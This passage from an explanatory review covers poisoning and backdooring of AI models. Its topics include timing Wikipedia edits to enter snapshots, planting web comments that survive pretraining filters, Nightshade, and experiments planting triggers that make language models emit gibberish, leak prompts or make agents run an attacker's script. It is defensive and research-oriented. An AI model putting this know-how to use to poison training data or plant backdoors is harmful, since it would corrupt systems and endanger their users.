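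He needs to know when the program will reach his page. It goes through the articles in a fixed order and at a fairly steady speed, so he can estimate the time from the previous snapshot:

*t* ≈ *t₀* + (*t′* − *t′₀*)

Here *t₀* and *t′₀* are the start times of the new and previous snapshots, and *t′* is when the program copied the page last time. If it copied the page seven hours into the last run, it will probably do so about seven hours into the next one. Wikipedia publishes the start times, and the attacker can work out *t′* from which edits appear in the previous snapshot.

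These predictions were mostly accurate to within about 30 minutes, and about 32% of the edits that volunteers reverted had stayed up for more than an hour. From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in one snapshot. The median for 35 other languages was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%, partly because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots. They made no edits, and their estimate doesn't account for edit limits and bans. Those would stop anyone from vandalising 6.5% of Wikipedia in a day, but would be less of an obstacle to an attacker targeting a few dozen pages.

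### Comments that survive the filters

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. About 97% of the documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many of those pages have comment sections, so an attacker can add text to them without owning them.

The usual objection is that developers don't train on raw web pages. Both TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* and Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of a MakeUseOf article, note that AI companies clean their data first. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much planted text gets through. They took pages from one Common Crawl release, CC-MAIN-2025-51, swapped real comments for planted ones of about 38 words, and ran the pages through the Dolma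 3 filters. They posted nothing on real sites. For a random page, they estimated the chance of success as

*P*(included) = *P*(page has comments) × *P*(comment survives text extraction) × *P*(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About one attempt in 750 would end up in the training data. Rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the pages. A filter for English text then kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Deduplicating whole documents made no difference.

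These filters stopped almost 95% of the planted comments, which supports the objection, but they also stopped about 93% of the pages that still had their original comments. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, and a 38-word comment barely affects the result. In another test, a language model rewrote the planted comments over several rounds, but this didn't significantly increase the number that got through, as would be expected if the rest of the page largely determines the outcome.

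An attacker can make up for low odds by trying many pages. Graf and colleagues assume the attacker needs 250 poisoned documents, a figure from earlier backdoor experiments. That would mean trying about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 if the attacker skips pages without comments. The real number is probably higher, because fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and the estimate ignores spam filters and moderators. The estimate also covers only one crawl and one set of data filters, and the large AI companies keep theirs secret.

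Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, a meaningless trigger string survived rephrasing in only 6.7% of documents, while a plain claim that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rephrasing therefore helps much more against a backdoor with an odd trigger than against ordinary propaganda.

Even when false claims reach the model, later training can weaken their effect. Graf and colleagues planted text in the pretraining data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, making up 0.1% of the total. The model then favoured the attacker's brand in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After the same clean post-training for both models, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to less than 3.

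Buying adverts does not get poisoned text into Common Crawl, because adverts load after the crawler has copied the page. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advert slots in Common Crawl and found no advertiser's text in any of them.

### Nightshade and poisoning as protest

Artists have their own reason to poison training data, since they can ask AI companies not to copy their work but can't enforce the request or check whether a company has followed it. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) built Nightshade, a tool that makes an artist's images harmful to train on.

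The tool targets text-to-image models, which learn from captioned pictures. These models train on hundreds of millions of images, but far fewer show any one thing, so an attacker who wants to corrupt what a model learns about the word "dog" only needs enough poisoned images to outweigh the dog pictures. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million images, more than 92% of nouns appear in fewer than 0.04% of the captions.

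Suppose someone wants an image model to produce cats when asked for dogs. Nightshade uses the feature collision from *Poison Frogs!*, making small changes to a captioned dog photo until an image model represents the photo much like a typical AI-generated picture of a cat. A model that trains on the altered photo learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

Shan and colleagues further trained existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL, on 100,000 new images. With 100 poisoned images, Stable Diffusion XL produced the wrong thing for 85% of requests for the poisoned concept. They counted an image as wrong if a classifier assigned it to any other concept, which happened with fewer than 8% of images from clean models. The damage also spread to related words, such as from "dog" to "puppy" and "husky". When they poisoned 250 concepts at once, the model's images became poor even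 for unrelated requests.

One hundred poisoned images make up a much larger share of a 100,000-image dataset than of one with 600 million. When Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch, the attack needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. LAION-Aesthetic has about 620,000 images related to "dragon", so at the same rate an attacker would need more than 12,000 poisoned ones. The attack on 250 concepts used 25,000 poisoned images, at least a fifth of all the new training data.

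Filters did badly against Nightshade in Shan and colleagues' own tests. A check of whether captions match their images caught 89% of crudely mislabelled pictures but only 47% of Nightshade's, and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. Removing the flagged pictures reduced the attack's success by less than 4 percentage points. Shan and colleagues suggested that a filter designed for Nightshade might do better, and in 2025 Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues built one called *LightShed*, which detects Nightshade's changes and removes them. Artists can't update pictures that a company has already downloaded, so a later filter can also remove the protection from those.

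People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. That is strong evidence of demand among artists, but nobody has shown that Nightshade damaged a commercial image model.

Protesters have since turned to text. Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, asks website owners to link to corrupted material that crawlers will collect. An anonymous source claimed in The Register that the project's members work for large US AI companies, according to Futurism. Other tools mainly trap crawlers and waste their time, whether or not any of the text reaches a training set. Nepenthes leads crawlers through endless links between pages of nonsense, and Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth does much the same with AI-generated pages. Rambler points out that outsiders can't show that the poison works on a large scale, because AI companies rarely discuss it.

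People also disagree about whether data poisoning is a good form of protest. An article from The Conversation, reposted on SoylentNews, compares it to historical civil disobedience and sabotage by workers, but warns that poisoners may be breaking US or UK computer misuse laws. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can often manipulate models this way but doubts that it counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. If a campaign succeeded, the people who rely on the chatbot would get the bad answers.

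### Whether anyone has backdoored a released model this way

As of October 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of someone planting a backdoor in a released model through the open web. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed both owner and images. They found one in CC-3M, and its new owner was only showing adverts. In LAION-400M, over 170 million images had changed since the dataset's release. They checked a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious.

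This is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The search didn't cover text, and most developers don't publish their training data. A model could also have a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

Several claimed cases of training-data poisoning are more simply explained as retrieval problems. In 2026, a reporter published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. In less than 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating it. The chatbots almost certainly found the page through web search, because a developer doesn't collect a page, retrain a model and release it within a day. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* nevertheless presents the case as training-data poisoning. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Newport and Jankowicz, 2025) describes a pro-Russian network,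 now usually called Pravda. When a chatbot repeats that network's claims, they could likewise have come from either training or search.

A good first test is to switch off web search. If the model still repeats the claim, it probably learned the claim in training. To confirm an attack, someone would also have to find the planted pages in the training data and ideally show that a model trained without them behaves differently. Usually only the developer can do that.

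### What dataset publishers and developers can do

Cryptographic hashes are the most direct defense against poisoning through expired domains. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The publisher records a hash of each image, and the trainer discards any download that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues reported their results, the publishers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, added hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

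Checking hashes discards many harmless images, because websites often change images for innocent reasons, such as resizing them. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million. LAION-400M's publishers made the check optional because many users would rather have a more accurate model. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but attackers can design images to fool it. Hashes also don't help if an image was already poisoned when the publisher recorded its hash.

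Wikipedia's snapshot program could copy articles in random order so that an attacker wouldn't know when to edit. Carlini and colleagues estimate that spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors. Editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would cut the vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth. Both methods depend on somebody noticing the edit, so they do little for pages with little activity, languages with few moderators or changes that look reasonable. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues don't report a change to the snapshots.

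Developers can also give trusted sources more weight, or accept a claim only if it appears on several independent sites. But Common Crawl has no official list of trustworthy sites, and an expired domain keeps its old reputation after an attacker buys it. Requiring several sites won't help much against someone who posts the same claim in thousands of comment sections. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, which would help against such comments but would also penalise many useful forums and blogs.

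Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of addresses, captions and hashes to record where data came from and prevent a publisher from secretly giving different users different data. A developer who discovers a poisoned site could use the log to find everything that came from it. But the log wouldn't show whether a recorded comment is true.

Graf and colleagues suggest improving filters by separating comments from the main text and judging them on their own, or by comparing two crawls of the same page and treating new comments as riskier. Poison that reads like normal writing is harder to filter. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted instructions for a backdoor in ordinary-looking technical documents, such as notes on a software change. Some of these documents contained no chat transcripts or strange symbols for a filter to detect. But Hu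 and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data, so they didn't test whether any filter would have stopped them.

### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*. It describes both of Carlini and colleagues' attacks and recommends hashes, digital signatures and provenance tracking. It also advises organisations to check data from outside suppliers before using it. The guidance is voluntary, and its checks are better at catching changes to data than at catching data that was bad from the start.

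Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data and pretrained components, but it doesn't name a particular method such as hashing. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a new EU law delayed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

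The company that sells a high-risk system often doesn't train the language model inside it. The company can test the model and ask the supplier for records, but it can't inspect pretraining data that the supplier keeps secret.

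## How much poisoned data it takes to backdoor a language model, 2021–2026

The estimate that an attacker would need to comment on about 190,000 random web pages assumes that 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor. The figure of 250 dates from October 2025. Before then, researchers who studied poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of it, so a dataset twice as large would require twice as much poisoned data.

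For large models, it matters a great deal whether an attacker has to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) backdoored a small model with 250 documents, which made up 0.0035% of its training data. In a dataset of 11 trillion tokens, an attacker would have to plant about 229,000 documents of that length if he needed the same share, but still only 250 if he needed the same number.

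### Poisoned instructions and feedback

Pretraining a language model is expensive, so most early experiments poisoned post-training data instead. By 2021, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues had shown that planted examples could turn an arbitrary phrase into a trigger, but only in small models that each did a single task. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues studied models that learn many tasks from written instructions and sample answers. They asked whether poisoning the data for a few tasks would also affect tasks the attacker had never touched.

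The attacker wants a model to judge any text that mentions James Bond as positive. The experiments used models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters (weights), trained on roughly 5,000 examples from ten datasets about sentiment or toxic language. Five of the datasets contained poison. In the stronger version of the attack, the poisoned examples were negative sentences about James Bond labelled "positive". After training on 100 of these, about 2% of the data, a 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled 92.8% of negative test sentences that mentioned James Bond. The test sentences came from 13 datasets not used in training. The attack worked even when the trigger was the phrase "this talentless actor".

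Wan and colleagues selected the planted sentences with a simple score:

*φ*(*x*) = Norm(number of times *x* contains the trigger) − Norm(*p*(positive | *x*))

Norm rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1, and *p* is the probability that another language model gives to the label "positive". Training on a sentence that already looks positive barely changes the model's weights, because the model already predicts the label correctly. The most effective poisoned examples mention the trigger often and look negative but are labelled positive. The attack also works with correct labels if the attacker picks lukewarm praise, such as "I found the characters a bit bland, but James Bond saved it as always". The model mislabelled 55.6% of the test sentences with 100 correctly labelled poisoned examples, and 77.6% with 400.

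A defender can use the same property, because examples that contradict the model's predictions produce large errors early in training. When Wan and colleagues removed the 6.3% of examples with the largest errors after two passes through the data, they removed half of the poisoned examples. A model retrained on the rest mislabelled 35.2% of the test sentences and lost 3% of its ordinary accuracy. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples so well that removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data.

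Wan and colleagues reported how many poisoned examples they planted, but they didn't test whether the attack's success depended on that number or on the poisoned share of the training data. To test this, they would have had to add clean data while keeping the poisoned examples the same.

Attackers can also poison the comparisons that people make between pairs of answers. These comparisons train the reward model, which scores answers during further training. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned them to create a trigger that would make a chatbot comply with any harmful request. Such an attacker needs to be among the people whose ratings the developer uses, a much smaller group than the people who can put text on the web.

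### Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data could survive post-training on clean data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning on good answers and direct preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between answers.

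The planted documents looked like chat transcripts. An attacker can't know what format the developer will use for chats, so Zhang and colleagues used the formats of five existing models, none of which matched the final format. They tested four attacks separately.

| Attack | Needs a trigger | What the attacker wants | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | Gibberish instead of an answer | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
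| Context extraction | Yes | The model repeats its prompt, which may be confidential | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreaking | Yes | Answers to harmful requests | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | No | A preference for one product, or a false fact | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Zhang and colleagues measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of *N* tokens,

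perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁))

where *p* is the probability that the judging model gave to each token before seeing it. If every token had a probability of 1%, the perplexity would be 100. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100 according to a separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

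The belief attack needs no trigger, so it can affect everyone who asks about the topic. One poisoned model answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California. But the main test compared only the probabilities the model assigned to two prepared answers, one for each side, so it doesn't show how often users would get the wrong answer.

The jailbreaking attack probably failed partly because safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The trigger still had an effect, but it often made the model ramble incoherently rather than comply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour. Backdoors did survive safety training in *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), but those backdoors were added by fine-tuning after pretraining.

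Zhang and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish attack. It worked about as well at 0.01% of the training data as at 0.1%, and it still survived post-training at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so this experiment also couldn't show whether the attack depends on the absolute amount of poison or on its share of the training data.

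Zhang and colleagues argued that poisoning 0.1% of the training data was realistic because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for OLMo, the open model whose training they copied. An attacker who could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, as Carlini and colleagues had estimated, would control about 0.27% of the total. The argument is weaker for newer datasets. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so the same calculation gives about 0.004%. That could still be enough for the gibberish attack, but it is far below the amount they used for their other attacks.

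### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, kept the number of planted documents fixed and changed the amount of clean data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, for a total of 72 models.

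Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then hundreds of random tokens. The aim was to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested this by having each model continue 300 ordinary text excerpts with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50, enough to make the text noticeably worse.

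None of the models trained on 100 poisoned documents had a working backdoor. With 250, the attack worked at every size. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, so the 420,000 poisoned tokens made up 0.0035% of its training data. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.00016%, about 22 times smaller. The perplexity increases below are approximate values from charts that Anthropic published with the results.

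| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The attack was weakest on the smallest model, but it should have been weakest on the largest if the share of poisoned data decided the outcome. With 500 documents, the rises were similar across the four model sizes, at about 355 to 460.

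Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could make up for the extra clean data they are trained on. The choice of trigger probably helps too, because ordinary text almost never contains the word SUDO in angle brackets, so additional clean documents do little to make the model unlearn what comes after it. If so, a common word might be harder to use as a trigger, because clean data would keep training the model on its normal use.

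In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a more specific payload. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on data that included poisoned documents, which switched from English to German after a made-up Latin phrase. They varied the share of poisoned documents from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate, here the share of triggered texts that the model continued in German, depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on. The attack needed somewhat more of them when many were in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the model's weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the rule.

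The experiments on gibberish are strong evidence that, for simple backdoors in models up to 13 billion parameters, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Anthropic says it is unclear whether this holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that the result helps attackers less than it may seem, because their main problem is getting any page into the dataset, and an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

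### Fine-tuning and further clean training

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and also taught that model to switch to German. The German backdoor took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate, whatever the size of the dataset.

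They fitted this curve to the German results, with *n* for the total number of examples and *k* for the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

Solving for *k* at a chosen success rate *s* gives

*k* = log(ln(*n*/2) / ln(1/*s*)) / log(1/0.9).

The dataset size *n* appears inside two logarithms, so it has little effect. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds about five to the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs. The curve matches the trend better than it predicts exact counts. It gives an 80% success rate with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the attack needed more in the experiments. The number also depends on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model's weights, the attack needed 90 poisoned examples instead of 20.

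Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found that it took about 50 poisoned examples to backdoor a model fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, even though every poisoned answer was just the word "Sure".

Training on clean data after the poisoned data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 subsequent clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero. Further clean pretraining weakened the German backdoor in Pythia much more slowly, and the speed varied with how they had mixed the poison into the data.

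Training against the payload worked faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%, and with Pythia, 2,000 reduced it almost to zero. This is encouraging for defending against payloads that developers already train against, such as answers to harmful requests, but less so for payloads that nobody expects, because developers would have no reason to include the right examples. They didn't put the models they had poisoned to produce gibberish through realistic post-training, so their 250-document result applies only to models straight out of pretraining.

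### Backdoors that make an agent run commands

A backdoored agent can do more damage than a backdoored chatbot that produces gibberish. Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could plant a backdoor in a command-line agent, which turns a user's request into commands for the computer to run. The payload was a command that fetches a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change what the backdoor does at any time by replacing the script.

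Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, poisoned data made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on command-line and general tasks, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

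They compared two ways of writing the poison. One was a demonstration, in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command, much like the chat transcripts Zhang and colleagues used. The other was a plain statement of the rule in ordinary technical writing, for example that a certain file path calls for that command.

They also compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger was a row of ten unusual Japanese full stops, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page or support ticket. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at Anthropic might type without the attacker doing anything.

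Hu and colleagues ran each test request 32 times and counted a success if at least one of the 32 answers contained the malicious command. The table shows this success rate and the single-try rate for plain statements after all three stages of post-training. All values are averages of three training runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, at least one hit in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least one hit in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
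|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues argue that 32 tries is a fair test because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For someone who makes a request once, the single-try rate is more relevant. The two rates also show that the backdoor works much better on some requests than others. If every try with the rare trigger had the same 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of requests (1 − 0.982³²) would have produced at least one success in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

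Results varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the ordinary trigger, the success rate over 32 tries ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Clean post-training made the backdoor more effective in the largest model. Its success rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages hardly changed it. This is probably because the model had learned the rule in pretraining but couldn't use it reliably until fine-tuning taught it the agent's format. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general tests and the clean one scored 58.3%, so these scores would not have revealed the backdoor.

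Plain statements worked far better than demonstrations, which reached only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chats can overwrite a response learned from demonstrations, but that later training never corrects a supposed fact learned from statements. That fits the results, but the statements came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in 20, so some of the difference could be due to variety.

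The gap between the two triggers is also hard to interpret because the types of request differed. Requests with the ordinary trigger asked the agent to set something up, sometimes from a remote script, so the malicious command was a plausible response. For the rare trigger, Hu and colleagues used tasks such as finding files and left out requests to download or install anything. They found that models trained without poison never produced the command, and that poisoned models almost never did when the rare trigger was missing. They don't report how poisoned models responded to the same setup requests when the path didn't contain "anthropic". Without that test, it's unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the trigger and how much on the type of request.

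### Number against share for the agent backdoor

The 0.1% of poison in these experiments was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 250-document result. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare trigger in the largest model, with a single training run for each amount. The success rate over 32 tries was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500, a difference that is most likely noise. Both rates are far below the 20.0% that one of the main runs reached with the full amount.

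These runs all used 100 billion tokens, so removing documents lowered both their number and their share of the data. Hu and colleagues also trained smaller models on smaller datasets, which allows a rough comparison at 50,000 documents with the rare trigger.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 50,000 documents | At least one hit in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
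| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three success rates aren't similar, as they should be if only the number of poisoned documents mattered, and the smallest model doesn't have the highest rate, which would be expected if only the share of poisoned data mattered. With one run per row and large differences between seeds, these results show at most that a fixed number of poisoned documents doesn't guarantee a fixed result for this kind of backdoor.

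Hu and colleagues found no successes in the five runs with 250 documents. This may not contradict the earlier result, because their documents were much shorter. If 500,000 of them made up 100 million tokens, they averaged about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues used more than eight times as much text in their successful runs, and more than three times as much in the 100-document runs that failed. Hu and colleagues' run with 2,500 documents, or roughly 500,000 tokens, is the closest match to those successful runs.

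The payloads and tests also differed. A model can produce gibberish without getting any particular token right, but the agent had to reproduce the attacker's exact web address inside a working command after three stages of clean training. So 250 documents is a reasonable estimate for a simple backdoor in a model before post-training. The available evidence suggests that an attacker needs far more to make an agent run a malicious command, though even 2,500 documents occasionally worked.

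Whether larger models are easier to poison also depends on the attack. In the James Bond experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the intended mistakes as a 770-million-parameter one. But when Wan and colleagues tried to make models fail at every task involving the trigger, the largest model was the least affected. Zhang and colleagues saw vulnerability clearly increase with model size only for context extraction. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, success rose with size for both triggers, but the largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so extending this worrying trend to commercial models is a guess.

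### Checking an agent's actions before they run

If a small number of documents can backdoor a model, filtering the training data has to be nearly perfect. If an attacker needs 250 documents and the filter catches 90% of them, the attacker can plant 2,500 and still get 250 through. Poison written as plain statements is especially hard to filter.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what an agent does. Whatever the trigger looks like, the agent has to issue a command before it can harm the user's computer. A separate program can inspect each command before it runs and block it or ask a person to approve it. The developer can also limit the agent to a list of permitted actions, or run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to important files. These measures matter most when the trigger is something ordinary, such as a file path with a company's name, because removing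 every such path from users' requests would make the agent useless for much of its work.

The argument is convincing for this payload, but Hu and colleagues didn't test any of these checks. Their malicious command has a recognisable form, but some legitimate software installs itself the same way, so blocking every such command would disrupt normal work. A list of trusted download addresses would probably work better. Other payloads are harder to catch. A coding agent could insert a subtle security hole into a program using only permitted edits, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining poison can plant such behaviour. Action checks also don't protect a customer who asks the appliance shop's chatbot for a refund number and gets the fraudster's, because the chatbot only displays text.

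Developers of large models could settle some of the uncertainty by planting harmless backdoors in their own training data at several rates and checking which ones remain after post-training, as Zhang and colleagues propose. That would measure the risk at a scale academic researchers can't afford, and the known backdoors could also be used to test detection tools.

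## Changing a trained model's weights directly, 2017–2026

An attacker who poisons pretraining data can't choose which documents the developer keeps, and later training may weaken what the model learned from them. If the attacker has the finished model, they can change its weights directly, test the result and try again until the attack works.

### The Trojaning attack

In *BadNets*, the attacker trained the network from the start. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2017) began with a finished network and none of its training data. Stamping a pattern on a few photos and training a little further often fails here, because the network already recognises the faces in those photos and the small change has less effect than its existing weights.

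Liu and colleagues therefore designed the trigger to suit the network. *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (2021) describes the attack in three steps:

1. The attacker picks a shape for the trigger, such as a small square, and adjusts its pixels until they strongly activate a few chosen neurons.
2. He reconstructs stand-ins for the missing training data by model inversion, which means adjusting an image until the network confidently assigns it to a given class.
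3. He stamps the trigger on some of these images, labels them with his target and retrains the network on stamped and unstamped images together.

The trigger already has a strong effect inside the network, so the retraining only has to connect that effect to the target label. Including unstamped images in the retraining preserves the model's other behaviour. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Network*, a lecture on the paper, Sgambati says the attack took minutes to hours and worked nearly 100% of the time in five applications, without reducing accuracy on normal data.

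To protect a published model, a company can limit who can overwrite the weights and regularly compare the deployed file with a trusted copy stored elsewhere. Keeping the training data secret does not prevent these attacks. A customer who rents the model can't see the file but can run a weaker check. *Sensitive Samples Revisited* describes how to find inputs whose outputs change noticeably if anyone alters the weights. The customer records the correct outputs while the model is known to be good, then runs the same inputs later and compares the results.

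### Fine-tuning a public model

With a language model, the attacker can write his own training examples instead of reconstructing any, and then republish the fine-tuned copy.

In 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, tested how much work the fine-tuning takes. She started with a harmless change to how a model writes names in JavaScript code. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* reports that she easily got it to switch from names like refundNumber to refund_number, even when her instructions asked for the first style. She then trained it to write code with a security hole that lets outsiders run their own commands on the machine. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that this took ten poisoned examples,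 about an hour and less than $100, and that larger models were easier to poison.

This is good evidence that the attack needs few resources, but weaker evidence of how well it works. Neither article names the model, describes a trigger or says how many requests she tested, so the ten examples aren't comparable with the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German with a measured success rate of 80%. If the model writes vulnerable code for everyone, it has no backdoor in the strict sense, and an ordinary code review could reveal the problem.

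Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It argues that this isn't very reassuring, because an analyst can take apart an ordinary program and work out everything it does, but nobody can yet do this with a model's weights. Semgrep sells security products, so it stands to gain from this worry, but its point about inspection is correct.

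The appliance shop's technician can best protect against a republished copy by downloading the model from the original developer and either comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published or checking its digital signature. This doesn't help if the shop wants a version that someone else has fine-tuned, because that file is supposed to differ from the original.

### Editing one fact with ROME

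Fine-tuning adjusts many weights at once, and the attacker can't easily predict what else will change. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed a much narrower method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They wanted to find out where a language model stores facts, not to attack one.

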